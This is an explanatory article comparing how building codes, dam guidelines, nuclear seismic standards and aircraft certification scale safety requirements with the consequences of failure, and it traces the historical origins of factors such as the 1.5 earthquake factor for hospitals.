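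Denmark also places more buildings in the top class, CC3. Homes and offices are in CC2 by default, but in Denmark they are in CC3 if people often occupy them and their highest floor is more than 12 metres above the ground. A six-storey Danish office therefore has a one-year target of 4.7, the same as the default for an ordinary office.

The values of K_FI are the usual 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with exceptions. The 10 per cent reduction for CC1 doesn't apply to foundations and retaining walls, or to any structure when the designer checks whether it might overturn or float. In some checks that involve soil, the designer uses K_FI to reduce the strength of the ground and materials rather than to adjust the loads.

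The ordinary factors to which K_FI applies are different too. In the main Danish combination, the factor is 1.0 on permanent loads and 1.5 on variable loads. For a beam with equal permanent and variable loads, the factored total is 2.75 times either load in the Danish top class, compared with 2.85 times in the middle class under the default factors. A multiplier of 1.1 therefore means little without the factors it multiplies. These totals don't show which beam is stronger, because Denmark also has its own factors for material strength.

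Denmark adds a tier above ordinary CC3 for occupied buildings of more than 15 storeys, hospitals of more than five storeys, grandstands, and industrial buildings whose failure would have an especially large effect on society. The multiplier is still 1.1, and the additional requirements concern who checks the work.

| Tier | Who must check the design |
|---|---|
| CC1 | The designer |
| CC2 | The designer; someone uninvolved in the design checks its basic assumptions |
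| CC3 | The designer; someone uninvolved checks all of it |
| CC3, especially severe consequences | As for CC3, plus a third party |

The uninvolved person may work for the same firm as the designers, but a third party must have no direct or indirect financial or organisational connection with them. Similar rules cover construction, except that the third party only has to examine the records of the earlier checks.

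Designers of tall buildings must also divide the structure into segments so that a given failure would kill no more than 500 people on average. The limit is 50 for parts of the structure in CC3 and 5 for parts in CC2. The annex assumes one person for every 15 square metres of flats or offices, so a limit of 500 people allows the loss of 7,500 square metres of floor. This rule limits the damage if a failure happens despite the use of K_FI to make it less likely, even if the cause is unknown.

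Under Danish Standards' 2021 rules, a designer could sometimes demonstrate robustness by adding 20 per cent to the partial factor on the strength of the most important members. The annex discourages this where other methods are available. It gives the example of a block of flats with hinged columns, where the extra 20 per cent would generally not be enough without strong connections through every floor.

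Danish Standards' *Consequences classes for building structures* (2021) reports uncertainty in practice about which consequence class buildings belong in, both during design and when authorities handle building cases. Bygningsreglementet's *Nationalt anneks til Eurocode 0* (2024), which replaced the 2021 annex, revised the robustness rules but kept the same reliability indices and multipliers.

### The second generation of Eurocodes

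European countries are now replacing the whole set of Eurocodes. SIST's *Eurocode* (2023), the Slovenian edition of EN 1990:2023, requires countries to adopt the new standard by September 2027 and withdraw conflicting ones by March 2028. LNEC, a Portuguese civil engineering laboratory, lists 18 March 2026 as the publication date of the amended EN 1990-1 for new structures and of EN 1990-2, a new part on existing structures.

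The older rules generally still apply. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) says the first generation remains the applicable standard in the United Kingdom until 30 March 2028, unless an authority or a project's specification says otherwise. It advises care in mixing the two generations, because the combination could be less reliable than either generation is meant to be on its own. According to Buildwise, a Belgian building research centre, engineers in Belgium can't apply EN 1990:2023 until the national annex comes out.

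The new standard has five consequence classes, with CC0 below the old three and CC4 above them. CC0 is for structures whose failure would matter very little. SIST's *Eurocode* (2025), a draft of the 2026 amendment, gives the example of a mast in an uninhabited area, while a mast that carries crucial telecommunications belongs in CC3. Designers of CC0 structures can use either the Eurocodes or other rules.

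In the new generation of Eurocodes, the multiplier K_FI becomes the consequence factor k_F. It still multiplies the factors on loads, and countries can still change its value, but it now appears in the compulsory part of the standard. DIBt, the German building-technology institute, says the new generation links failure probability more strongly to consequences. For ordinary loads the change looks modest, since StruSoft, which sells structural design software, found the same factors for CC1 to CC3 in a working version as in the current rules. Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for EN 1990, still gives 3.8 as the central reliability index and leaves the final target to national authorities. The drafters also kept the familiar load factors instead of adopting a set that minimised total cost.

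The draft amendment adds a definition of risk as the sum of all possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. By that definition, a full concert hall can carry more risk than a small office even if it is less likely to collapse.

A revised annex covers only the management of quality in design and construction, whereas the old one combined reliability targets, multipliers and supervision. It has separate provisions for design quality, design checking, construction quality and site inspection, which Formichi presents as a way to ensure that a structure achieves the reliability its design assumes. The main text now calls for measures against gross errors, which its calculations still leave out. The annex is still informative rather than mandatory, partly because countries have different legal systems for supervising construction.

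CC4 has the least guidance, although its failures would be the worst. An engineer can look up the extra load for a concert hall, but not for a CC4 structure. StruSoft notes that the new Eurocodes do not fully cover this class and that designers may need additional provisions. The scope given in EVS's *Eurocode 8*, the Estonian listing of the new earthquake standard, excludes both CC0 and CC4.

### Earthquakes

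The first-generation earthquake standard, EN 1998-1, sorts buildings into four importance classes and multiplies the earthquake load by a factor γ. The recommended values are 0.8 for buildings of minor importance, such as farm buildings, 1.0 for ordinary buildings, 1.2 for schools and assembly halls, and 1.4 for hospitals, fire stations and power plants. K_FI doesn't apply to the earthquake check.

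The factor of 1.4 looks far more generous than a K_FI of 1.1, but it reduces the probability by less, because strong earthquakes become rarer only slowly as the shaking increases. Under the power law behind EN 1998-1, with the exponent k at its usual value of 3, multiplying the load of the ordinary 475-year earthquake by γ gives a load with a return period of

T ≈ 475γ³ years.

For γ = 1.4, γ³ is 2.74 and the return period is about 1,300 years. A 40 per cent increase in the load makes the design earthquake less than three times as rare, whereas 10 per cent more steel made failure nearly seven times less likely for Köhler's bar with a normally distributed load.

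The new EN 1998 drops the importance factors and sets return periods directly. It also splits CC3 into CC3-a and CC3-b, so there are still four levels. For the "significant damage" limit state, which uses the 475-year earthquake for ordinary buildings, the new periods are close to those the old factors implied.

| Old importance class | Old factor γ | Return period from 475γ³ (years) | New class | New return period (years) |
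|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.8 | 243 | CC1 | 250 |
| II | 1.0 | 475 | CC2 | 475 |
| III | 1.2 | 821 | CC3-a | 800 |
| IV | 1.4 | 1,303 | CC3-b | 1,600 |

Only the top class changes much. With k = 3, a return period of 1,600 years corresponds to a factor of 1.50, which ASCE 7 also uses for essential facilities.

The return periods are longer for "near collapse", a more severe limit state. JRC's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) gives them as 800, 1,600, 2,500 and 5,000 years for the four levels. Over 50 years, the chance of an earthquake stronger than the one in this check is about 3 per cent for an ordinary building and 1 per cent for a building in CC3-b. Countries can also change these default periods.

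Specifying return periods instead of factors makes little difference to the required strength at a typical site, where k is about 3, but it matters more where k is much higher or lower. If k is 1.5, designing for a 1,600-year earthquake instead of a 475-year one multiplies the load by 2.2. The old factor of 1.4 would have provided only for an earthquake with a return period of about 790 years.

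## How do the rules for dams, nuclear facilities and aircraft scale with the death toll?

EN 1990 leaves dams and nuclear installations largely to other rules, and the highest category in ASCE 7 is the one for hospitals, although a dam failure can kill far more people than the collapse of any hospital. Engineers who design dams, reactors and airliners use their own severity scales, which differ in the size of their steps and in what they require for the most severe category.

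### Dams

Engineers classify a dam by the harm its failure would do downstream, not by its condition, so a sound dam above a town is in a higher class than a crumbling one above an empty valley. FEMA's *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013) describes how a dam's class can rise when people build houses in the valley below. The owner may then have to pay for a larger spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past the dam.

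Engineers find a dam's class by assuming a breach, calculating how quickly the reservoir would empty, following the flood wave down the valley and estimating how many people would die. The Canadian Dam Association's *Dam Safety Guidelines* (2013) tell them to consider both a sudden failure in fine weather and a failure during a flood, and to include any other dams the wave would destroy. Engineers count only the harm that the failure adds to the harm the flood would have done anyway. The association warns that different methods can give very different estimates of the death toll.

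The class determines the inflow design flood, which is the largest flood the dam must be able to store or pass safely. The guidelines aren't law, but most Canadian provinces have rules that draw on them, according to Ouranos (2023), a climate research organisation in Quebec. The table gives the Canadian targets and, in the last column, the flood FEMA recommends for a similar dam in the United States.

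| Canadian class | Deaths if the dam fails | Design flood, traditional method | Design earthquake, traditional method | Minimum for both, risk-informed method | FEMA's design flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 100-year | 100-year | 100-year | 100-year |
| Significant | Unspecified; people present only temporarily | 100-year to 1,000-year | 100-year to 1,000-year | 1,000-year | 1,000-year |
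| High | 10 or fewer | One-third of the way from the 1,000-year flood to the probable maximum flood | 2,475-year | 2,475-year | Probable maximum flood |
| Very high | 100 or fewer | Two-thirds of the way | Halfway from the 2,475-year earthquake to the one for the extreme class | 10,000-year | Probable maximum flood |
| Extreme | More than 100 | Probable maximum flood | 10,000-year, or the largest credible earthquake | 10,000-year | Probable maximum flood |

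(Environmental, cultural or economic losses can also put a Canadian dam in a higher class. FEMA has only three classes, and its middle one assumes that a failure would probably kill nobody.)

The probable maximum flood is meant to be the worst flood that could reasonably happen at the site. FEMA recommends it for any dam whose failure would probably kill at least one person, so a dam above a single farmhouse has the same standard as a dam above a city. The Canadian guidelines raise the required flood in steps according to the dam's class. If the 1,000-year flood on some river peaks at 1,000 cubic metres per second and the probable maximum flood at 2,500, a high-class dam there must pass 1,500, a very-high-class dam 2,000 and an extreme-class dam 2,500.

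American dam owners can sometimes justify designing for a flood smaller than the probable maximum. Engineers simulate the probable maximum flood with and without a dam failure. If the failure would add no significant harm, because the valley would be deep under water anyway, they try smaller floods until they find the largest one in which failure would add significant harm. FEMA advises against designing for less than the 500-year flood if a dam's failure would endanger lives.

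Designing for a larger flood can also have drawbacks. A wider spillway may send more water downstream in ordinary floods, and a taller dam releases a bigger wave if it fails. FEMA adds that spending money to prepare for the probable maximum flood may leave less for preventing more likely causes of failure.

### A limit that keeps falling as deaths rise

In 2013 the Canadian Dam Association endorsed the risk-informed method, though it accepts that many owners lack the resources for a full version. For dams in the top three classes, this method adds a limit on the yearly probability of a failure that kills N or more people:

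P < 10⁻³ / N.

The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for ten deaths, 1 in 100,000 for a hundred and 1 in a million for a thousand. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths always gives 0.001 deaths a year, so a disaster ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The association says that society's aversion to large disasters should also influence the target when more than 100 lives are at stake, but it doesn't say by how much. Owners must reduce the risk further, until it is 100 times below the limit, unless the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A separate limit for the person most exposed to the dam sets the maximum risk of death at 1 in 10,000 a year, regardless of how many other people are at risk.

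A dam whose failure would kill many people must survive more than the 10,000-year flood to meet the limit. Suppose that floods are the only danger to a dam, and that it always survives any flood up to the 10,000-year one. It must also survive at least nine in ten larger floods if its failure would kill 100 people, and at least 99 in 100 if its failure would kill 1,000. The traditional method makes no such distinction, since both dams can be in or near the extreme class, where every dam must withstand the probable maximum flood.

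### How engineers estimate the probable maximum flood

To make the estimate, meteorologists first collect records of the largest storms over the river basin, along with storms that fell elsewhere but could have hit it on a different track. They then work out the most moisture the air could hold there at that time of year, and multiply each storm's rainfall by the ratio of that maximum to the moisture actually present. If a storm dropped 300 millimetres of rain from air that held two-thirds of the possible moisture, they count it as 450 millimetres. The largest results give the probable maximum precipitation.

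Hydrologists feed this rain into a model of the basin fitted to past rainfall and river flows. They assume the soil is already saturated. Where snow matters, the Canadian guidelines require two calculations for spring, one with the maximum rain on a 100-year snowpack and one with a 100-year rainstorm on the maximum snowpack. Hydrologists then use the larger flood. The association says combining both maxima would be unreasonable because snow accumulation and spring rain are independent.

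The guidelines also require the dam's crest to stay above most of the waves that wind raises during the design flood. The check uses a 100-year wind for a low-class dam but only a 2-year wind for the top three classes, because a severe gale is unlikely to arrive during a flood that is already extremely rare.

These steps don't produce a probability. Engineers can use a record of yearly floods to estimate the flood with a 1-in-100 chance of occurring in any given year, but the Canadian guidelines discourage extrapolating such records beyond the 1,000-year flood, and beyond about 500 years the statistics give only an order of magnitude. The probable maximum flood avoids this problem because it is an estimate of a physical limit. Its probability would be close to zero, so the guidelines don't assign one. They also warn that designing for it can create a false sense of safety.

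The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) challenges the assumption that such a limit exists. The committee found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound, and noted that storms have exceeded past estimates of the maximum. It considered the scaling for moisture a plausible safety factor that lacks a solid scientific basis. The data are also sparse. For much of the eastern United States, the estimate depends heavily on how far meteorologists think they can move one storm, which dropped 780 millimetres of rain on Smethport, Pennsylvania, in four and a half hours in July 1942, according to a measurement from a mason jar.

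Estimating maximum rainfall involves a good deal of judgement. According to FEMA's guidance, when dam owners pay for a study of their own basin instead of using the government's regional figures, the new estimate is often 5 to 25 per cent lower, and occasionally less than half the regional figure.

The committee proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period". This definition no longer assumes an upper bound on rainfall, and it lets the figure change as the climate warms. The committee expects that climate models detailed enough to simulate individual storms could supply the probabilities within a decade. Until then, it recommends improving the existing method with radar data and adjustments for climate change.

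The committee left the choice of probability to federal and state agencies. By its rough assessment, current estimates of the maximum correspond to yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill someone. If all of them had a standard of 1 in 10,000, roughly two a year would be exposed to catastrophic failure, which the committee thought the public would be unlikely to accept.

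The thousandfold range causes a problem for any rule that uses a fraction of the maximum, as the Canadian table does. Suppose that the size of a flood grows with the logarithm of its return period, as wind speed does in ASCE 7. If the probable maximum flood on one river is a 10,000-year event, a flood one-third of the way up from the 1,000-year flood has a return period of about 2,200 years. If the probable maximum flood on another river is a 10-million-year event, the same rule gives about 22,000 years. Two dams in the same class would have standards with return periods that differ tenfold, and nobody would know which dam had the higher standard. For this reason, FEMA recommends that agencies stop using such fractions.

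### Nuclear facilities

For earthquakes, nuclear engineers set a probability instead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Natural Phenomena Hazards Analysis and Design Criteria for DOE Facilities* (2025) covers reactors and laboratories under the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, but not commercial power plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates. Each structure, system or component has a seismic design category from 1 to 5, based on the radiation dose people would receive if it failed and nothing else limited the release. The unit of dose is the rem, a hundredth of a sievert.

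Categories 3 to 5 follow ASCE 43, a standard for designing nuclear facilities to withstand earthquakes. The standard sets a performance goal for each category, which is the highest acceptable yearly probability that an earthquake damages a component more than is permitted.

| Seismic design category | Dose to a worker nearby | Dose to the public | Earthquake rules | Yearly performance goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
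| 1 | Under 5 rem | – | ASCE 7, risk category II | – |
| 2 | 5–100 rem | 5–25 rem | ASCE 7, risk category IV | – |
| 3 | Over 100 rem | Over 25 rem | ASCE 43 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | – | Far over 25 rem, or over 25 rem for many people | ASCE 43 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | – | As for category 4 | ASCE 43 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

(These thresholds are for government facilities, and there are similar ones for toxic chemicals. "Far over" means by a factor of ten or more. The department then requires designers to consider categories 4 and 5, without a fixed dose that separates the two.)

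The earthquake rules for a hospital therefore match only the second-lowest level of the nuclear scale. That scale uses radiation dose as a proxy for deaths, and the number of people exposed matters only at the top.

ASCE (2005) combined the five categories with four limit states, which specify how much damage a component may suffer and still function. The limit states range from "short of collapse", which suits a building that people only need to escape from, to "essentially elastic", which allows almost no permanent deformation and might suit a tank that must not leak.

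The choice of limit state can affect the required strength much more than the category does. On a site where the ordinary rules would require the Seattle building's steel braces to have a strength of 12.5 per cent of the building's weight, the Department of Energy's factors raise this to 83 per cent for a category 1 structure that must stay essentially elastic. That is nearly seven times the ordinary requirement, compared with 1.5 times for a hospital.

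The department applies the same five categories to floods and wind. A component that would be under water must be safe from the 10,000-year flood in category 3 and the 25,000-year flood in category 4. These periods match the earthquake goals of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, because the department assumes that anything submerged fails. If the water would only push against a component, the periods are 2,500 and 6,250 years. The margin in ordinary structural design is supposed to make up the remaining factor of four.

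For tornadoes, the return periods are 50,000 and 125,000 years. The department cites traditional practice at commercial power plants as one reason, and says the extra protection doesn't add undue cost. For category 5, it gives no return period for floods or wind and refers designers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance. American nuclear power plants, like high-hazard dams, have long relied on probable maximum precipitation for flood protection, so a plant can be designed to a probabilistic standard for earthquakes but for a supposed worst case for rain.

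### Aircraft

Aircraft engineers classify failure conditions rather than whole aircraft. A failure condition might be the loss of all hydraulic power or a false reading on every airspeed display. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to meet the American rules for airliner systems and gives a maximum probability for each class.

| Class | Typical effect | Term for the permitted probability | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
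|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | – | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew can't be relied on to do their tasks; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

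A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur on average once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. No test programme could confirm such a figure directly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. For example, two independent hydraulic systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

The calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as a burst tyre that cuts both sets of pipes, the combined probability rises to about 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. A hidden fault can raise the probability even more. If a backup can stay broken for up to 1,000 hours before anyone inspects it, it has on average about a 0.5 per cent chance of having already failed when the main system does, and the probability of losing both is 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour.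 The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to look for common causes and to eliminate significant hidden faults where practical.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If the failure of one valve would cause a crash, a manufacturer generally can't satisfy the FAA by showing that the valve fails less than once in a billion hours. The aircraft needs another safeguard that prevents the crash if the valve fails.

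The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from dividing up a larger allowance. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and attributed roughly a tenth of them to faults in aircraft systems. They wanted Concorde to have fewer than one severe accident from system faults per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁻⁹.

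The FAA doesn't treat 10⁻⁹ as an exact cutoff. A calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and a design that meets the limit can still fail certification if experience suggests that the failure could happen. The calculation also leaves out much of what might cause a crash, just as calculations for buildings leave out gross errors in design. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew mistakes, and it deals with errors in complex software through checks on how manufacturers develop and test the system.

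### Comparing the scales

| Scale | Reduction in the tolerated probability from one class to the next | Death toll above which the requirement stays the same | Basis of the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dams, FEMA | 10 times, then unknown | 1 | Supposed worst case |
| Canadian dams, traditional method for floods | Up to 10 times, then unknown | About 100 | Supposed worst case |
| Canadian dams, risk-informed method | 10, 2.5 and 4 times for the design event; in proportion to deaths for failure | None | Probability |
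| Nuclear facilities, ASCE 43 | 2.5 times, then 4 times | Classes depend on dose | Probability |
| Aircraft systems | 100 times | 2 | Probability, plus the ban on single failures |

The steps between aircraft categories are much larger than those in the Eurocodes, where structures in each class are about eight times less likely to fail than those in the class below. But the aircraft scale starts with minor problems, such as spilled coffee and extra work for the pilots, whereas even the lowest Eurocode class covers structural collapse. The FAA defines "multiple" deaths as two or more, so a fault that would kill two people has the same probability limit as one that would kill 400. Only the Canadian risk-informed method keeps getting stricter as the death toll grows into the hundreds and thousands.

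The units also exaggerate the difference, because the aircraft limit is per flight hour for each failure condition, while the building limit is per year for the whole building. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would have a 3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of a catastrophe each year. That is higher than the 2 × 10⁻⁴ yearly chance of collapse in an earthquake that American codes allow for an ordinary building.

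Whether engineers design to a probability or a worst case depends partly on what they can measure. Airlines log the failures of valves and pumps over millions of hours, so a designer can add a second pump and multiply two known failure rates. Dam engineers have perhaps a century of rainfall records to judge storms that may come once in 10,000 to 10 million years, and they can't add a backup dam. By designing for a supposed worst case, they avoid estimating a probability they can't check, but this also hides how safe each dam is.

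## Where did the increments come from?

American hospitals have to resist 50 per cent more earthquake force than offices because of a factor that engineers put into a building code in 1976. They can't have derived it from a target failure probability, because codes didn't have such targets yet. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) dates the research on targets to 1970–1985 and their adoption in codes to later years.

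Committees set some of the numbers behind today's classes by agreeing on figures that seemed reasonable. Code writers calibrated others to match older designs, and computed the rest from data or from an earlier choice.

| Number | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 on earthquake loads, American essential buildings | Judged | Damage to hospitals in 1971 |
| Reliability index of about 3, ordinary American members | Calibrated | Designs that met the codes of the 1970s |
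| Old factor of 1.15 on wind loads, American essential buildings | Probably computed | Ratio of a 100-year wind pressure to a 50-year one |
| Collapse chances of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, American risk categories II to IV | Calibrated | Buildings designed to the existing rules |
| Reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, Eurocode middle class | Largely calibrated | Earlier codes |
| Half-point steps in the index between Eurocode classes | Judged | Apparently, round powers of ten |

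### The San Fernando earthquake

On 9 February 1971 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck the foothills north of Los Angeles. FEMA puts the death toll at 65, and Wiley (2000), in *Living Where the Earth Shakes*, at 58. Most of the victims died at two hospitals.

Olive View Hospital had opened a month earlier. Its main building had stiff upper floors above an open ground floor, so the ground-floor columns took most of the sideways movement. The building nearly collapsed, and three of its four stair towers fell away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Like a Battleship,’ Olive View Is Built to Ride Waves*, two patients died because a power failure stopped their life support, and a falling ambulance shelter crushed an employee. A county commission found that the hospital complied with the building code but that the code had shortcomings, including that it did not account for such strong shaking.

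More people died at the nearby Veterans Administration hospital, where the buildings that collapsed dated from 1925, before California had earthquake codes. The newspaper reports 49 deaths there and the International Code Council reports 46. (Wiley describes this hospital as newly constructed, probably confusing it with Olive View.) Another concrete building on the same site was undamaged. *Earthquake Design Criteria for Structures* (Housner and Jennings, 1977) shows photographs of that building and of Olive View, and attributes their different outcomes to the criteria used to design them.

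Before 1971, engineers designed hospitals much like other commercial buildings, according to FEMA's *The Role of the NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions* (2021). California's legislature responded with a hospital safety law in 1972. STRUCTURE magazine reports that the rules have applied to hospitals since 7 March 1973, which may be why some accounts give the later year. *Program Overview*, from HCAI, the state agency that runs the programme, says the law is meant to keep hospitals operational after an earthquake. That goal doesn't specify how much strength a designer should add.

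### Why 1.5?

FEMA traces the importance factor to the 1971 earthquake, the hospital law, similar rules at the Veterans Administration, and the 1976 edition of the Uniform Building Code (UBC), a model code that western states used. (Elsewhere, FEMA's history dates the factor to the 1996 UBC, apparently a misprint.) The factor raised the design force by 50 per cent for some critical buildings, but FEMA doesn't explain why the committee chose 50 per cent rather than 30 or 100. The Los Angeles Times' *New Seismic Building Codes Being Drafted by Engineers* explains that the UBC took its earthquake chapter from the "blue book" of the Structural Engineers Association of California, so the committee members were probably practising engineers.

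The people who set the importance factor had little to compute it from. FEMA describes the earthquake maps in codes of that period as qualitative and not firmly tied to calculations of how often strong shaking occurs. An engineer using those maps could not have worked out how much rarer a 50 per cent stronger earthquake was, or how much less likely a building designed for it was to fail.

The factor of 1.5 for hospitals may have been chosen to cover the shaking at Olive View. The Los Angeles Times reports that a later version of the code required new buildings to survive an acceleration of 0.40 times gravity, and hospitals 50 per cent more, or 0.60. Researchers at Caltech estimated the peak at Olive View in 1971 at about 0.53. A factor of 1.5 would have covered that, but 1.25 would have fallen just short. This may be a coincidence, and FEMA's history doesn't mention it. The engineer who designed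 the replacement hospital took the fault under the site into account and used 0.69, about 1.7 times the ordinary requirement.

Other codes have different factors for similar buildings. The first European seismic standard recommends 1.4 for hospitals, and IISEE's *Seismic Importance Factor, I*, a table of values from Pakistan's code, gives 1.25 for hospitals with surgery and emergency treatment areas.

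Extra strength alone would not have solved the problems at Olive View. The National Institute of Building Sciences, in its commentary on FEMA's 2020 provisions, notes that some requirements can't be scaled. A code can require 50 per cent more strength, but a rule against weak storeys either applies or doesn't. Extra strength also doesn't help a hospital that loses its power supply. Today's rules cover more of these weaknesses. For example, if a falling canopy could block ambulances from the emergency entrance, the canopy must meet the same structural standard as the hospital.

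Housner and Jennings were sceptical of simple multipliers for unusual projects such as dams, nuclear plants, high-rise buildings and long bridges. They wrote in 1977 that where structures differ in importance and in the consequences of failure, engineers generally can't reduce the design criteria to "a simple rule of thumb". They wanted the project engineer to decide case by case. They regarded the building code as a consensus about ordinary buildings, which saves their designers from making such judgements.

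### ATC 3-06

After the earthquake, the federal government paid for new seismic rules. About 85 experts, including Housner and Jennings, produced the Applied Technology Council's *Tentative Provisions for the Development of Seismic Regulations for Buildings* (1978), usually called ATC 3-06. ATC 3-06 sorted buildings by use into "seismic hazard exposure groups". A building's group and the local earthquake hazard together determined which structural systems, heights, construction details and methods of analysis the designer could use. FEMA calls this a major departure because a building's use had previously affected little beyond the design force.

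The Applied Technology Council described acceptable earthquake risk as "a matter of public policy" for a government body to decide. Officials were to consider the available knowledge, the reasonable means of protection, the risks people accept from other hazards, and the economic and social effects of a major catastrophe. To compare earthquakes with other hazards, Vrouwenvelder's slides list the yearly chance of death as 1 in 50,000 for earthquakes in California, 1 in 13,000 for car travel and 1 in 9,000 for accidents at home.

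Public bodies didn't necessarily state their decisions as numbers, which engineers need to calculate the size of a beam. For example, a table from Portola Valley, a town in California, rates the acceptable risk for hospitals and fire stations as "extremely low" and for regional highways and bridges as "low".

ATC 3-06 also introduced R, the response modification coefficient by which designers divide the earthquake force. The Applied Technology Council based the values of R on how different structural systems had performed in past earthquakes. FEMA adds that the coefficients were meant to keep design forces roughly the same as under previous methods, and that advocates of steel, concrete, wood and masonry had strong feelings about the right values for their own materials. Engineers had no accepted method for calculating and validating R until 2009. The extra 50 per cent for a hospital is therefore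 a judgement applied to a design force that was itself set partly by judgement and partly by calibration to earlier methods.

The preface warned, in capital letters, that nobody should adopt the provisions until engineers had made and compared trial designs. FEMA sponsored those trials and published the first edition of its own provisions in 1985. The trials were meant to show whether the rules were workable and enforceable and what they would cost, but they could not show how often the resulting buildings would collapse.

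### Calibrating the American load factors

The main American study for other loads came out in 1980. Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues calculated the reliability index β for beams, columns and other members that met the codes of the time. It was typically around 3 for gravity loads and around 2.5 for combinations with wind. They then chose load factors to keep new designs near the values they considered representative of good practice. ANSI A58.1-1982, the predecessor of ASCE 7, adopted these factors.

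The central American target therefore comes from calibration. Vrouwenvelder's list of published targets from around 1985 has an index of 3.0 for the United States, and ASCE 7 still uses 3.0 for a member that would fail gradually in an ordinary building. The differences between risk categories are harder to explain by calibration. The 3.0 could come from the 1980 study, but ASCE 7's round steps of a quarter or half a point above and below it look like a committee's choice.

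The old wind factor is the clearest example of one that code writers could have calculated. *UFC 3-310-01 (2005)*, an American military design standard, lists factors for essential facilities of 1.50 for earthquakes, 1.20 for snow and 1.15 for wind. Under the relation that Zhou and Fong quote, a 100-year wind exerts 1.14 times the pressure of a 50-year wind, so a factor of 1.15 almost exactly doubles the return period. The decision to design a hospital for a wind twice as rare, rather than five or ten times as rare, was still a judgment.

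### Targets that came after the rules

Code writers introduced importance factors before they set the tolerated chances of collapse that now accompany ASCE 7's earthquake rules, so they didn't derive the factors from those chances. The National Institute of Building Sciences explains that FEMA's provisions had no numbers for collapse until 2009, more than thirty years after the UBC introduced the factor of 1.5. It describes the stated performance as "judged to be inherent" in the requirements.

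The 10 per cent chance of collapse for ordinary buildings came from analyses of structures designed under existing rules. According to the commentary, it is roughly equivalent to what ATC 3-06 suggested in 1978, that a building designed to its provisions had less than a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years. For higher risk categories, the institute says the importance factors "roughly" halve the probability at each step. The published probabilities for categories III and IV have since fallen slightly. If they had determined the factors, the factors should have changed too, but they have stayed the same.

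The design earthquake has a similar history. It is two-thirds as strong as the maximum considered earthquake, a fraction the institute attributes to historical precedent. That fraction gives roughly the level of shaking that designers in coastal California were already using.

The commentary is candid about what the probabilities mean. They are useful for comparing designs under fixed assumptions, but are "not intended to imply that the actual failure rates will be that large". Nor does the institute suggest that failure rates of that size would be acceptable. It believes the real rates are lower, for four reasons:

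- Records of past damage suggest better performance.
- The calculation of R ignores the help a building gets from the columns and beams that carry its weight.
- The analysis makes conservative assumptions about uncertainty.
- Most buildings are somewhat stronger than the minimum.

Only the first of these is based on observed damage, and the passage gives no figures for any of them. The institute also concedes that engineers don't yet understand well how the risk changes between regions of low hazard, where it should be far below the target of 1 per cent in 50 years, and regions of higher hazard, where it reaches the target.

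### From the Nordic report to the Eurocode

European researchers wrote down numerical targets earlier. Vrouwenvelder's timeline starts with a Dutch study by Ligtenberg in 1971 and includes a 1978 report from the Nordic building-regulation committee, NKB. The NKB table gives one-year reliability indices for three levels of consequence and three types of failure.

| Consequences of failure | Ductile, with extra capacity | Ductile, without extra capacity | Brittle |
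|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Serious | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Very serious | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The five different indices in this table correspond to tolerated probabilities of about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ a year. Moving down one row or one column to the right makes this probability about ten times smaller. The familiar half-point step in β therefore probably comes from rounding a tenfold reduction in probability.

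The Eurocode's one-year indices for its three reliability classes are the same as the Nordic column for brittle failure. Its drafters kept the steps for worse consequences and dropped the distinction between types of failure. Once they had chosen the half-point step, they could compute a load multiplier of about 1.1 from it. (The Eurocode's 50-year steps in failure probability are closer to eightfold, mainly because of rounding.)

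CEB, the European concrete committee, published a table in 1980 with the same range of indices, from 3.1 to 5.2. Its rows depend on loss of life and its columns on economic damage. Vrouwenvelder labels these targets as yearly. Calgaro and Gulvanessian say that CEB's 1978 proposal used what appears to be the same range of probabilities, but over 50 years. The steps between classes are tenfold on both readings, but the required level of safety differs between them by a factor of about fifty.

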